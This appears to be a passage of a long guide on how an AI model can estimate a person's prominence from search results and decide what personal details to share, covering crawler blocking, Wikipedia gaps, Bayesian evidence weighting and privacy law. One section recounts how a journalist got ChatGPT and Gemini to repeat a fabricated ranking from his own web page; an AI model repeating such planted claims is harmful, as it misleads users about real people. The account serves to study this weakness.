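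A badge can therefore show that someone passed a notability check, gathered an audience, proved their identity or paid a monthly fee, depending on the platform and the year. Search results rarely show which. An assistant can use a badge to help connect an account with a person, but the badge should add little or nothing to an estimate of prominence.

### Thomas Germain's hot dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether he could get AI assistants to give him a false reputation. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. This took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The rest of the ranking included invented reporters and real journalists who had agreed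 to appear.

Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the ranking to users who asked about the subject, according to Germain, quoted in CleanTechnica (2026). Claude did not. Germain says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that a tip led him to try it.

Germain's test is direct evidence that deployed assistants can accept a claim of prominence from a single page that its subject wrote. But Germain asked who the leading people in a field were, not whether a named person was a public figure. One test also can't establish how often each assistant fails, or whether Claude would have resisted a better forgery.

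Gizmodo notes that hardly anybody searches for this subject, so Germain's page had almost no competition. A person can appear to lead a narrow field by inventing fewer pages than a broad one would require. This makes it harder for an assistant to judge prominence within a field, which it has to do to recognise the engineer who writes standard tables for bridge loads.

The solution is to check whether the field exists apart from the person. Bridge engineering has journals, professional bodies and public agencies that use the tables, and their pages would exist even if the engineer had never put her name online. Competitive hot dog eating among technology journalists had no organiser, no venue and no other competitor who had written about it. One more search for the South Dakota championship would have returned little besides Germain's own page.

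## Reading thin results for people who are prominent offline

Unlike Germain, whose title was backed only by a web page, many people have a real public role and almost no web pages. An elder who settles most of the land disputes in a district, or a preacher whom half a province hears on the radio, may have no more search results than a receptionist. Little or nothing may be left once people-search listings are set aside. How strongly a thin result suggests a private life depends on why it is thin, and an assistant that takes it as a sign of a private life in cases like these will make a false-private error.

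### Why the pages are missing

Search engines mainly match text, and some people's public lives produce very little of it. A radio station may post recordings of a preacher, but a search for his name won't find them unless somebody has typed it into a title or transcript. Similarly, a weekly paper may have written about a union leader for thirty years but put only the last five years online, or scanned its old issues as images without searchable text.

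Wikipedia's cruft multiple page, kept as humour, says that a person's Google hits equal their notability times a "cruft multiple". This multiple depends on the language of their country, popular interest in their field, and how comfortable they and their fans are with technology. The page compares three equally notable people. A Sri Lankan folk singer has a multiple near zero, an American college football player has an average one, and a blogger who also designs websites has an enormous one because of blog posts, plugs on other blogs and reprinted press releases. If all three had a notability of 100 and multiples of 0.05, 10 and 500 (invented figures), they would get 5, 1,000 and 50,000 hits. Nobody has measured such multiples, but differences like these could make it misleading to compare the singer's hits with the blogger's.

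Search results can also be thin for prominent people whose careers ended before the web. A minister who resigned in 1979 may have been on front pages for years, but those pages are now in library databases that search engines mostly can't index. On the open web, his name may appear only in a list of former ministers. People like him are especially hard to find while they are still alive, because an obituary is often the first long article about them to appear online.

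Some countries are also poorly indexed. Thelwall told a mailing list of internet researchers that commercial search engines probably have a significant international bias, which he attributed to the history of the web rather than to language. Crawlers find pages by following links, and sites in countries that came online early have had more time to attract links. The study he cites is from 2004, so the bias may have changed since then.

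An assistant's search can also miss pages because of the language of its query. Suppose a user asks in English about an Ethiopian priest named Workneh. Local pages write his name as ወርቅነህ, which a search for the Latin spelling may not match. English pages might call him Workineh or Werkneh, so a search for one spelling can miss pages that use another. Adding the English words "district religious leader" makes the search even less likely to find him if every page about him uses an Amharic title.

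Local offices produce records that are public but hard to search. A county may publish its board's minutes as scanned documents, and residents may learn who runs the water board from a notice in the town hall.

Old pages also disappear. When a local newspaper closes, its website often goes too, and a council that redesigns its site can break every old address. The Internet Archive keeps copies of many lost pages, but more than 340 local news outlets are limiting its access to their journalism, according to a report linked in Deck's *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (2026).

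An assistant may still have access to the text of a page that has been offline for only a few days. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each crawler a different version of their text, then asked chatbots about the sites to see which version they returned. Many of the chatbots still returned the text after the sites had been offline for two weeks, because they or a search engine had stored it. The experiment did not cover sites that vanished years ago.

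Seiden and colleagues began with 22 chatbots, but only 18 gave them information about the researchers' websites. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, often replied that they could find no person or company of that name. Since the websites existed, this is direct evidence that an assistant's "nothing found" can reflect a failure of its search tool rather than a lack of information on the web.

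Paywalls seem to do little to keep national news out of AI answers. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four AI models with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. The answers covered an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time when it came from a paywalled outlet and 70% when it came from a free one. The models could usually find the same story free elsewhere, and some cited paywalled pages directly. Bridgman and Owen conclude that paywalls work only when an outlet's journalism has no easily accessible substitute. A county newspaper's investigation of the county treasurer may well have none, but the audit did not test this because its seven outlets were all national or from big cities.

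### News sites that block AI crawlers

Newspapers can also keep out AI companies' crawlers. A site publishes a file called robots.txt, which lists which bots may collect its pages. Bots can ignore the file, so some sites also use software that blocks unwanted ones.

AI companies use separate bots for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can still turn up in a live search. OpenAI says that if a site blocks OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search answers won't show it, though it may still appear as a bare link. Anthropic says that blocking Claude-SearchBot may make a site less visible in search results, and that blocking Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving its pages for a user.

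Blocking spread quickly among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the files of more than 3,000 news sites that a media-rating organisation considers reliable. The share that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Among sites that the organisation rates as sources of misinformation, the share was about 9%.

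The biggest news sites block more. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American sites blocked at least one training bot and 71% blocked at least one retrieval bot. The second figure probably overstates how many of these sites any one assistant loses access to, because BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, the source of both figures, counts a site if it blocks any of four retrieval bots. Sites most often blocked Claude-Web (66%), which is not among the three bots Anthropic now lists.

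Figures for a single company's bots are easier to interpret. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* gives these figures for 70 large publishers in July 2026, chosen to show a range of practices. For comparison, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the web in general.

| Sites | Block OpenAI's training bot | Block OpenAI's search or retrieval bots |
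| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable news sites, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 53% | 45% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Top UK and US news sites, reported January 2026 (BuzzStream) | 62% | 49% (OAI-SearchBot), 40% (ChatGPT-User) |
| 70 large publishers, July 2026 (FT Strategies) | 56% | 23% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| The web in general, 2025 | not given | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) |

The samples differ too much for the rows to show a trend. But in each of the three news samples, more sites block OpenAI's training bot than its search or retrieval bots. News sites also block retrieval far more often than other sites do.

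Some publishers now block every bot they haven't approved. Reuters and Time began doing so in May 2026, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, changed its policy the same month. Deck reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default. The Journal's list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with its parent company. ChatGPT may therefore have access to a Journal profile that another assistant can't read, and the person profiled would look more prominent to ChatGPT.

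A well-known publisher can be entirely absent from an AI tool's sources. In a small experiment, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, tested four AI tools on British news with 100 queries. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC as a source for any answer, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview. IPPR attributes the BBC's absence partly to the broadcaster's efforts to keep AI companies out. Google's rules may explain why Gemini and AI Overviews differed. A site can refuse to let Gemini use its pages and stay in Google Search, but it can't leave AI Overviews without blocking the crawler that Search depends on. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample allow that crawler at least some access.

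Assistants can also sometimes return text from sites that block their crawlers. Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC widely in the same experiment even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. In the experiment by Seiden and colleagues, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from the websites both when the sites were offline and when their robots.txt files disallowed every bot. One reason is that many assistants rely on an outside search engine. Claude, for instance, returned text that only the search engine Brave's crawler had received. But the researchers only tested websites that had been open to crawlers at first. So if a newspaper blocks crawlers, an assistant can't assume either that it can still get the newspaper's pages or that it can't.

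### Losing the profile and keeping the listing

Blocking changes the mix of pages in the results as well as their number. Newspapers block AI bots because articles are expensive to produce and they want to be paid for them. People-search sites want visitors, so they have much less reason to block a bot that might send some. There seem to be no figures on how many people-search sites block AI crawlers, but the low rate for the web in general suggests that most don't.

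Suppose a search engine with full access returns ten results for Maren Tolvik, the county treasurer: the county's page about her, a long profile and four other stories from the local newspaper, and four people-search listings. If the newspaper blocks an assistant's crawler, the assistant loses all five stories. If more listings fill the gap, its ten results are one county page and nine listings. If the assistant also overlooks the county page, Tolvik looks just like the receptionist.

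This leaves the assistant with the wrong information as well as too little. It no longer has the report on the audit, which users have good reason to ask about, but it has several copies of Tolvik's home address. A false-private error may at least stop it from repeating the address. The greater danger is that it still recognises her as a public figure from the county's page and fills out its answer with whatever else it found.

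No published test has measured how often an assistant loses a person's newspaper coverage and keeps their listings, so the evidence for this is indirect.

### Little-known sources in AI search

AI-written answers may leave out even a local newspaper that is openly accessible online. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, February 2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results, using 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. The AI Overviews linked significantly more often to the 1,000 most popular websites and significantly less often to little-known ones. The text of the answers was also less varied.

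If search results include fewer links to little-known sites, the user could see nothing about someone covered only in small outlets, while the results for a film star would hardly change.

These results may not apply well to searches for people. The queries were all in English, and none of the study's seven topics was people. The study measures variety by comparing the sentences of one AI answer with each other, and the extracts of ten separate pages with each other, so one connected answer would probably score lower even if it drew on all ten pages. The finding about little-known sites is also unclear. The study's supplement gives the share of domains outside a list of the million most popular as 23.3% for AI Overviews and 21.2% for ordinary results, which suggests the opposite. The two calculations may weight the sites differently, or the loss may fall mainly on moderately popular sites.

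British data also suggest that AI tools rely on a few large publishers. In IPPR's experiment, ChatGPT drew on the Guardian for 58% of its answers. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to calculate a standard index of market concentration and concluded that AI tools concentrate attention on fewer news brands than other ways of finding news do. IPPR's queries were about news in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about searches for a named person.

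### Who is missing from reference works

When an assistant finds little news about someone and turns to Wikipedia, a missing article can mislead it, because the absence can look like a considered judgement that the person doesn't matter. Donna Strickland is a Canadian physicist who, with Gérard Mourou, developed a way of producing very short and intense laser pulses in the 1980s. She had already been president of the Optical Society, a large professional body, when a volunteer reviewer declined a draft Wikipedia article about her in May 2018, saying its references did not show that she qualified. That October she and Mourou, who had had a Wikipedia article for years, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and an article about her appeared the same day.

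In September 2018, the month before Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize in Physics, a search for "Donna Strickland Wikipedia" would have suggested that she was a private individual. An assistant could still have learned that she was prominent among physicists from her papers, her university's page about her and the Optical Society's list of past presidents.

Such gaps are more common for some groups than for others. In 2011 Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue compared Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, using thousands of names from other biographical sources. Wikipedia usually had more articles about women than Britannica, but relative to Britannica, it was more likely to be missing articles about women than about men. In 2021 Francesca Tripodi found that less than 19% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, and that editors were more likely to nominate women's biographies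 for deletion than men's, even when the women met the site's criteria.

Region matters in a similar way. English Wikipedia has far more biographies of Europeans and North Americans than their share of the world's population would suggest, partly because its editors need published sources that they can find and read. Such sources are scarcest where search results are thin. A missing article about the Sri Lankan singer and a shortage of web pages about her may therefore have the same cause, and an assistant shouldn't count them as two separate signs of obscurity.

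### When absence counts as evidence

A thin result is strong evidence against prominence only if a prominent person of that kind would almost certainly have had a fuller one.

In an invented example, a user asks about a supposed national politician in a well-indexed country, and the probability that the person is prominent is 20% before the search. Only 2% of real national politicians there have a thin result, compared with 60% of people who aren't prominent. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.03, so a thin result lowers the probability from 20% to under 1%. The assistant can then be fairly confident that no such politician exists, or that it has the name wrong.

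In the second case, the user asks about a supposed district religious leader in a country with few indexed pages. In that country, 50% of real leaders have a thin result, compared with 70% of people who aren't prominent. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.7, so the probability falls only from 20% to 15%, and the assistant has learned little from the search.

The two results could look identical. Nearly all the difference comes from how often prominent people have thin results. A prominent religious leader is 25 times as likely to have a thin result as a prominent politician.

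Thin search results are weaker evidence that someone isn't prominent when newspapers block the assistant's crawler. Suppose 30 of 100 prominent local officials have thin results in a search with full access, and another 25 would have them if one newspaper's coverage were missing. If 40% of those newspapers block the crawler, ten more officials get thin results, for a total of 40. Private individuals have hardly any newspaper coverage to lose, so their rate stays at about 60%. Blocking therefore raises the ratio of the officials' rate to the private individuals' rate from 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 to 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. If the probability that someone is prominent starts at 20%, a thin result now lowers it to 14% instead of 11%.

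Finding little about someone is stronger evidence against their prominence when the search is better. Suppose the assistant searches again for the religious leader in the local language. The second search finds good evidence for 60% of the real leaders whom the first one missed, which leaves 20% of all real leaders with thin results in both. It finds good evidence for only 5% of the others with thin results, which leaves 66.5% of all the others with thin results in both. The ratio after two failed searches is 0.20 ÷ 0.665, or about 0.3, and the probability falls to 7%. If the second search succeeds, it may show that the person is a real leader.

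### What a false-private error costs

Suppose Workneh, the Ethiopian priest, chairs the committee that distributes food aid in his district, and the regional auditor has reported that some of last year's grain went missing. A resident asks an assistant in English what the auditor found. The assistant searches his name in Latin letters, finds two unrelated people and a wedding photograph, and replies that it can't discuss a private individual.

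The resident gets no answer. The reply also wrongly implies that the priest's handling of the grain is nobody else's business, and the resident may believe it.

These errors also affect some officials more than others. A user will probably get an answer about an official in Ohio or Bavaria, but not about one in a poorly indexed place. Even within one country, an official whose only local newspaper blocks AI crawlers gets more protection than one whose newspaper doesn't, although neither has a better claim to privacy.

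Some people with a public role have good reason to stay hard to find. The leader of a persecuted religious minority may be known to thousands of followers but keep his name off the web for safety. An assistant that links his name to his role for a stranger could put him in danger. This risk is a reason to consider who is asking and what they are asking for, but it doesn't justify treating every official with few web pages as a private individual.

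### Second searches

The most useful second search depends on the likely cause of the thin result.

| Likely cause | What to search for next |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong language or script | The name in its own script, with the local word for the office |
| Uncertain spelling | Two or three other spellings, each with the name of the district |
| Local office | The office and place without the name, such as "county treasurer" and the county, to see who holds it |
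| Prominence through speech or broadcasting | The station, programme or congregation, and its schedule or staff list |
| Career before the web | The post and the years, in lists of former holders, library catalogues and digitised newspapers |
| Paywalled or blocked newspaper | The event it reported, in audit reports, court rulings, minutes and other outlets |
| Dead link | The title of the missing page, or an archived copy of its address |

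Most of these searches are for the role or the event rather than for more information about the person. This is quicker, since a county has only one treasurer but may have several people called Tolvik. It is also safer for private individuals. If the user is wrong and Tolvik is a receptionist, a search for the county treasurer brings up someone else's name and reveals nothing about her, whereas repeated searches for "Maren Tolvik" would bring up her old addresses and the eviction.

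For the priest, the assistant could search in Amharic for the district's food aid committee and the regional auditor's report. If either search shows that he chairs the committee, the assistant has found his public role and probably the answer to the question. If two or three such searches find nothing, it should stop, because further searching is likely to turn up more private details than evidence of a public role.

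## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to say

An assistant may still have conflicting evidence after it has sorted the pages by person, set aside the copies and considered why some results are thin. It has to combine that evidence into one probability, then decide which details that probability justifies sharing. The worked examples below use invented frequencies, ratios, harms and benefits.

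### Combining the evidence

Suppose two searches for a name turn up ten people-search listings and two long profiles by independent publishers, all about the same person. The assistant starts from odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that the person is prominent.

It treats the ten listings as one piece of evidence. Among the same 1,000 people as before, 78 of the 200 prominent people (39%) have ten listings in their results, compared with 400 of the 800 others (50%). The likelihood ratio is 0.39 ÷ 0.50 = 0.78. Two independent profiles turn up for 60 of the prominent people (30%) and 8 of the others (1%), a ratio of 30. Multiplying gives the new odds:

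0.25 × 0.78 × 30 = 5.85

Odds of 5.85 to 1 are a probability of about 85%. Counting people gives the same answer. About 23 of the 60 prominent people with profiles also have ten listings, as do 4 of the 8 people with profiles who aren't prominent. So about 23 of the 27 people with both are prominent, which is 85%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that prominent people with profiles are as likely to have ten listings as prominent people without them. In practice, articles may push listings out of the results. If only 30% of the prominent people with profiles had ten listings, the count would be 18 out of 22, or 82%, so the assumption matters little here. The starting odds matter much more. If users mostly ask about neighbours and dates, and only one person in 20 is prominent, the same evidence gives a probability of 55%.

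Now take away the profiles. The ten listings alone lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.195, a probability of 16%. But an assistant might treat each listing as separate support with a ratio of 1.5:

0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4

That is a probability of about 94%, so someone nobody has written about now seems more likely to be prominent than the person with two profiles. The mistake is easy to miss because each listing raises the probability only a little. The first raises it from 20% to 27%.

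Repeated reports should add little to the evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) takes a formula from earlier statistical work, in which k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. The formula applies to numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for web pages.

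### How well models combine dependent evidence

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can do this kind of calculation. Each of their 2,976 puzzles had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that issued three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the three reports from one source ranged from fully independent to identical. When the prompt gave the degree of dependence as a number, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three identical reports almost the weight of three independent ones when they were worth only one.

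Search results don't come with such a number. In 998 of the puzzles, the researchers described the dependence in words instead, and Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer only 319 times and Sol only 435 times. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because the prompt no longer contained all the information needed for an exact answer. An assistant reading about Ilse Corrand on four websites has even less information, because it has to work out for itself that they share a supplier.

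Telling a model to count each source only once helped Haiku when a source's reports were identical, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because the models discarded real evidence. The instruction should do little harm with people-search listings, which are nearly copies of each other. It would do more harm if an assistant applied it to a newspaper that had investigated the county treasurer three separate times.

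Models also differ in how much they consider whether reports are independent when nobody asks them for a calculation. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, making the reports independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. So a model that can discount repeated evidence may not do so in an ordinary answer.

Having several AI agents search and vote may not help either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share an underlying model or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests. Their agreement adds little if all three read the same ten listings.

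This evidence about assistants is indirect. None of these experiments asked a model to judge a person's prominence.

### The threshold for speaking

A probability of 85% doesn't settle what the assistant should say, because a mistake about someone's job does less damage than a mistake about a bribe. Let p be the probability that the person is a public figure in the part of life that a detail belongs to. If they are, sharing the detail brings a benefit B. If they are a private individual, it does harm H. Staying silent counts as zero. Sharing is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

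p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, use the same formula for the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H). If treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, a doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat when it isn't very probable, with chemotherapy, before which they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis.

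For an assistant, the harms and benefits might look like this:

| Detail | Harm if private | Benefit if public | Share above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career facts, such as a post or a published book | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Criticism of public acts | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Family details | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Home address | 50 | 0 | Never |

At 85%, the assistant can describe the person's career and report criticism of their public acts, but it should leave out their family. An assistant that double-counts a receptionist's ten listings and arrives at 94% would repeat an accusation against her, and it would be just below the level at which it would also name her children.

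Nobody has measured these harms and benefits, and people will disagree about them. The disagreement is easier to see after working out how a given threshold weighs one error against the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats patients at a 5% chance of disease counts a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Likewise, an assistant that repeats criticism at a 50% chance that the person is a public figure counts an accusation against a private individual as no worse than leaving a voter without an answer, which few people would defend if asked directly.

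The calculation also covers only the person's status, so the assistant still has to check that the criticism is accurate and about the right person. The value p refers to a public role, while the earlier calculation estimated prominence. The assistant should therefore use a lower figure for someone who is widely known but holds no public role.

### Why prominence never justifies giving a home address

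The simple formula assumes that sharing a detail harms only private individuals. An address can harm anyone. If sharing it harms a public figure by h, the expected gain becomes:

p × (B − h) − (1 − p) × H

When h is at least as large as B, this is never positive, even if p is 100%. Including a treasurer's home address has almost no benefit, because a voter can write to the treasurer's office. The harm grows with fame, since more strangers have a grudge or a fixation, so greater prominence strengthens the case for leaving the address out.

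The European Court of Human Rights rejected the opposite argument in *Alkaya v. Turkey* in 2012. A newspaper had reported a burglary at a well-known actress's home and given the address. She objected only to the publication of the address. According to Guillemin (2012), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, a Turkish court dismissed her claim because she was a public figure, although she said that repeated disturbances had made her afraid to stay at home alone. The European court unanimously found a violation of her right to private life and awarded her €7,500. It also ruled for another Turkish actress after television stations broadcast footage of her kissing another celebrity, which had been secretly filmed at her home (Mouriquand (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights condemns Turkey over famous actress’ ‘kiss video’*).

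Guillemin suggests exceptions, such as a politician who buys an expensive house with money of dubious origin. The house is part of that story, but readers still may not need the exact address. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), a journalist wanted to report that the city's police director lived two hours' drive away. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the address related to a matter of public concern, but held that the state could forbid him to publish the street and house number while he remained free to name the town. An assistant can usually name the town and leave out the street and house number too.

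The New Jersey statute in that case, Daniel's Law, protects judges, prosecutors, police officers and some other officials. It is named after a federal judge's son, who was shot dead in 2020 by a man who had compiled a dossier on the judge. Smalley (2026) reports in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* that the man had found her address through people-search sites.

American law on this remains unsettled. Smalley reports that a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version in October 2026, partly because it let officials sue data brokers without first asking them to remove information. Another federal appeals court is considering a free-speech challenge to New Jersey's version (Baranauckas (2026), in *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). In August 2026, New Jersey's highest court ruled that officials can win without proving that a broker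 acted negligently, which some lawyers think makes the law easier to challenge, according to Mondaq's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*. But these cases are about what a state can punish, and an assistant can decline to give out an address even when publishing it is legal.

The assistant also has to check the pages it cites, because if it leaves out a person's address but links to a people-search page that lists it, anyone who clicks can still find the address.

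### A nurse, a religious leader and a shopkeeper

Three invented people show how the whole procedure works. The ratios come from earlier examples, except the 20 for the district notice.

| | Petra Lindqvam, nurse | Daudi Mrekwa, district religious leader | Owen Tarrick, shopkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | "My mother's new home nurse is Petra Lindqvam. What should I know?" | "Did Daudi Mrekwa handle the grazing dispute fairly?" | "What can you tell me about Owen Tarrick?" |
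| Results | Ten people-search listings | A district notice naming him as chair of the land committee, and a radio schedule | Ten reports, from six independent publishers, of one argument with a customer |
| Ratios | 0.78 for the listings, 0.37 for fewer than two independent sources | 0.7 for so few results, 20 for the notice | 13 for two or more independent sources, 0.235 for a single burst of coverage |
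| Probability of prominence | 7% | 78% | 43% |

The listings for Petra Lindqvam agree on her age and relatives, so they probably concern one woman. They contain nothing the user needs. At 7%, she is well below even the threshold for career facts.

But the user has a good reason to ask whether she is a qualified nurse. The threshold formula gave no value to telling people about a private individual, which is wrong here because a nurse's licence matters to a patient's family even if the nurse is unknown. The assistant can look her up in the state's licence register. If one entry matches her name and town, it can say whether her licence is active or suspended. It should leave out the age, relatives and past addresses it has already seen.

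**Daudi Mrekwa.** The radio schedule describes him as a preacher from the same district. This helps to show that the notice is about the right man, so the schedule counts as an identity check and gets no ratio of its own. The 78% probability is well above the threshold for describing his role but only just above the one for criticism. Before repeating any accusation that he favoured one family, the assistant should look for better evidence of his role. Two pages are too little evidence to judge whether he was fair. The assistant should tell the user how little it found, because a vague answer might suggest that nobody had complained.

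All ten reports about Owen Tarrick appeared within eight days and concern a quarrel about a refund. At 43%, he is above the threshold for career facts, so the assistant can say that he runs a hardware shop and give its address, which he advertises. It should leave out the quarrel, since 43% is far below the 75% needed to mention it.

Suppose the user asks instead about "the refund video". Repeating the story does less harm because the user has already seen it. If the harm falls from 12 to 2 and the benefit stays at 4, the threshold falls to 33%, and the assistant can summarise what happened, with the date and Tarrick's own account. It still has no reason to mention his divorce when the question is about the video.

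### What American defamation law adds

American courts divide people into public and private figures when they decide defamation cases. A public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The categories come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974):

- An all-purpose public figure has such "persuasive power and influence" that the label covers every part of their life.
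- A limited-purpose public figure has entered a particular public controversy in order to influence how it turns out. The label applies only to that controversy.
- An involuntary public figure has done nothing deliberate to earn the label. The court thought such people "must be exceedingly rare".

Elmer Gertz was a lawyer who had served on city committees and appeared at an inquest into a killing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was a private figure, because he was not generally famous in the community and his part in that case did not make him a public figure. An AI assistant that found a web page for each of his committees might have concluded that he was a public figure.

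Tarrick's position resembles that of the plaintiff in *Time v. Firestone* (1976), a woman whose divorce had made the news. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she was not a public figure because she had no especially prominent role in society and had not pushed herself into a public controversy to influence it. Arguing about a refund probably doesn't count as entering a public controversy either. If Tarrick used his week of fame to campaign against the refund laws, he would start to look like a limited-purpose public figure, and his campaign, though not his divorce, would be open to comment.

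The limited-purpose category is the most useful part of this law for an assistant because it ties a person's status to a subject. But the categories are hard to apply, and McKechnie (2014) compares sorting plaintiffs into them to nailing a jellyfish to a wall. They also determine what someone must prove after a publisher has said something false, while an assistant usually has to decide whether to volunteer something true. Whether someone is a public or private figure in a defamation case therefore doesn't determine whether details such as their job or medical records are private.

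### European criteria after Google Spain

European law is closer to the assistant's problem because it deals directly with searches for a person's name. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Their rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page by searching their name, but the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

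The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014), written by the EU's data protection authorities, lists 13 criteria for these requests and says none is decisive by itself. It treats "a role in public life" as broader than "public figure". Politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually have such a role. Public figures are a smaller group, whose functions or commitments bring them some media exposure. To decide whether a role justifies access, the regulators suggest asking whether the information would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct.

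On this test, Lindqvam has a role in public life as a nurse, although she is not a public figure. A suspension would be relevant because it bears on her work, but an eviction would not be. Tarrick probably has a role in public life as a trader, so a ruling that he sold dangerous heaters would be relevant. The quarrel is closer to what the regulators call a "trivial or foolish misdemeanour", which they are more willing to remove if public debate about it has ended or never took place.

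An assistant could use several of the regulators' other criteria directly. The regulators are more protective of people under 18, and of information about health, sexuality or religious belief. They also give weight to risks such as stalking, and suggest that something published 15 years ago may be less relevant than something published last year. Mrekwa's religion would normally be sensitive, but here it is part of the public role the user is asking about.

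These guidelines interpret a directive that the EU has since replaced. They were written for ordinary search engines, although the authorities say the ruling could also apply to other intermediaries. An assistant can take good questions from them, but they don't establish what European law now requires of it.

### Search results as evidence in court

No court appears to have ruled on whether a long list of search results proves that someone is a public figure, though a few have come close.

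According to the High Court of Australia, Michael Trkulja sued Google because searches for phrases such as "melbourne criminals" returned his photograph among those of convicted criminals. He complained that the results implied, among other things, that he was "such a significant figure" in the underworld that a website about Melbourne crime recorded events involving him (quoted by Barry Sookman (2018)). In 2018 the court allowed his claim to continue. The case is a warning about how easily a page of search results can give someone a reputation. It doesn't support treating the results as evidence of what Trkulja actually was, because the dispute was over what they might lead an ordinary person to believe.

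According to the California Court of Appeal (2014), the trial judge in a California case linked to the disappearance of the American student Natalee Holloway admitted foreign newspaper articles and books about the investigation. The judge ruled that this evidence did not establish that the plaintiffs were limited-purpose public figures, even though the story had been heavily reported.

In another American case, described by the law blog Smithblawg (2013), a woman sued Google because its search suggestions linked her name to drugs for erectile dysfunction. She lost because she had already sued Yahoo! over something similar, which the court said had made the association a matter of public concern. This reasoning is circular, because her objection to a false impression created the records that made the impression legitimate. An assistant could make the same mistake if it counts pages about a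 lawsuit when judging someone's prominence.

### Contextual integrity

One objection is that prominence is the wrong thing to estimate. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues, in her theory of contextual integrity, that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its social context. According to *Say Something Else* (2026), privacy on this view is neither secrecy nor control. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

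Lindqvam's agency can appropriately tell a patient's daughter when the nurse will arrive, but an assistant shouldn't tell the nurse's former partner the same thing. The nurse is equally prominent in both cases, so someone who judges only her prominence would miss the difference.

The objection is right in many cases. It explains why the assistant can tell the user Lindqvam's licence status, and why it can give out an estate agent's business number without checking whether the agent is famous. It also suggests how much to say. *Say Something Else* asks how much information is sufficient for the purpose, and in the New Jersey case the name of the town was sufficient.

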